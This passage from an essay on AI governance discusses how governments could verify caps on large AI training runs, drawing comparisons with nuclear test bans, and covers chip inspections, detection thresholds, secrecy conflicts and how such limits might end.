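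Inspectors could use compute accounting at declared data centres. The owner would record what every chip did, and inspectors would check the record by re-running some of the work on computers both sides trusted. They would then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run. Engineers could also make such a run impractical by restricting how much data flows between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might get enough network capacity to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run.

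A state might also refuse to let inspectors in, or to explain a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define such a refusal as a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the state was hiding a worse one. Finally, employees might report a breach, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart (late 2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025) both conclude that governments could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI development, but that most of the technology to do so does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested.

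| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Missing or extra chips | Could start immediately | Governments must let inspectors in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any kind of breach | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Already exists | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |
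| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | One design might take under two years, then fit existing chips | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Power sensors and re-running of declared work | Unexplained chip time | Needs years of research | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Some versions are common | May not withstand a determined state, and owners may have to replace older chips |

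Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. That is plausible for declared sites, but for secret ones governments would depend on chip records, intelligence and informants.

### How small a violation could inspectors catch?

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips for several months. The run of 5,000 chips for 90 days is about that size, but it performs only 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. The same chips would need about 19 months to reach the cap, which would give inspectors and informants more time to notice them. Newer chips are faster, so a cheating government would need fewer of them or less time.

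Inspectors would have to account accurately for the use of declared chips. By the same arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> would use 8 per cent of that, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> less than 1 per cent. If inspectors assumed the chips reached 40 per cent of their rated speed when the true figure was 45 per cent, they would miss 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than a whole run at the cap. For this reason Baker and colleagues list better estimates of how close chips can get to their rated speed among the main research problems.

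The same percentage error also hides larger runs as data centres grow, and Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter is doubling every nine months. Better training methods make the model from the largest undetectable run more capable every year, even if the smallest run that inspectors can detect stays the same size. The designers of seismic networks did not have this problem, because a 500-ton explosion is no more powerful now than in 1996.

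### Inspection and secrecy

Seismic records from Norway revealed little about how a Soviet bomb worked. But an inspector who reads a company's training code could learn its most valuable methods, and anyone who stole a finished model would have the whole product. Khrushchev refused to let even a few teams look at Soviet rock, and governments may be much less willing to let a rival's inspectors look at their best AI.

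METR faced a mild version of this conflict in October 2026, when Anthropic gave it unusual access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, much of which METR thought had more than one plausible interpretation.

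Companies can share some numbers without revealing as much to competitors. A loss curve shows how well a model predicts text, but not how the company trained it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve less than two weeks later. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, but they would answer to independent organisations, not to a foreign government.

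Baker and colleagues hope to avoid the choice between inspection and secrecy by automating the checks. Sealed computers that both sides had examined would analyse the data and report only whether the work matched the declaration. Engineers would have to secure the computers against the governments that hosted them, and no one has yet built a system that rival governments trust. Verification could also concentrate power in whoever controls it, particularly if the same equipment can switch off a country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

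### When a limit would end

Most proposals for limiting AI development treat the limit as temporary, because their proponents expect safe AI to bring large benefits. Finke examined nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke considers several ways to end a limit or relax it in steps:

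- A fixed term is clear and has many precedents. But if developers expected the limit to expire, they could spend the time preparing for a race.
- A council of experts could relax the limit once the risk had fallen, but governments might disagree with its judgment or give different weight to unemployment and human extinction.
- A treaty with no end date would keep the limit even after the danger had passed. Under international law, countries generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal.

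He recommends a fixed period, a new organisation to work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, one month more than the 1963 test ban requires. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a country that had kept to the limit would have time to respond. If construction becomes faster, the notice period would have to be shorter.

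Under a more specific condition in Pachocki's proposal, developers could pass the first limit once they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. This links the limit to evidence about danger, but someone would still have to decide when the new tools were good enough. Governments tightened limits under the Montreal Protocol as evidence of harm improved, whereas an AI agreement of this kind would loosen them as evidence of safety improved. Companies that wanted to build larger models would therefore have a strong interest in producing that evidence.

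Ending a cap suddenly could be dangerous. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the cap without being able to use them fully. If methods improved by 1.9 times a year, then on the day a two-year cap ended, developers could train a model as if they had 3.5 times as much compute. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would lift the limit gradually and restrict research on new training methods, although such research would be harder to monitor than the use of thousands of chips.

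### Objections to the nuclear comparison

An underground explosion sends seismic waves into other countries whether or not the government that caused it cooperates. Training an AI model sends out nothing comparable, and this is the most serious objection to reasoning from nuclear tests. AI is closer in this respect to biological weapons, which governments banned without any way to check compliance. The Soviet Union broke that ban for years. Unlike growing germs, which a laboratory can do with ordinary equipment, a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could count those chips, but only if governments let them in. Moscow refused foreign inspectors in 1963 but accepted American seismic stations in 1986, so a government that refuses at first may later agree.

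Software is also easy to copy. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium as well as a design, but anyone with a copy of a trained model and some chips can run it. In November Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A cap on new training would not recall a model like that, but it could prevent more dangerous models from being built, and developers could keep new ones inside closely guarded data centres. The number of chips someone has also limits how many copies they can run at once. The case for a cap is therefore convincing for harms that require very capable models or many copies, but much less so for harms that a criminal could cause with one copy of an existing model.

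Governments carried out the nuclear tests, while private companies train most of the leading AI models. This could make an agreement easier to enforce in some countries, since governments can license companies, fine them and protect employees who report violations. Several companies have also asked for common limits, but their support does not bind their governments. Scher and Thiergart expect the most determined violations to come from states, so an agreement would have to cover government projects as well as commercial ones.

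Weapons laboratories lost some work when nuclear tests stopped, but few civilian businesses depended on the explosions. AI earns its developers large sums, and governments expect it to speed up economic growth. The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent because it restricted profitable chemicals. However, manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. A cap on the largest training runs would leave most uses of AI alone, and companies could still sell their existing models. Baker and colleagues think that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some broad export bans, which would let American companies sell more chips. That might win over chip manufacturers, but AI developers would still have to give up the income they expected from more powerful models.
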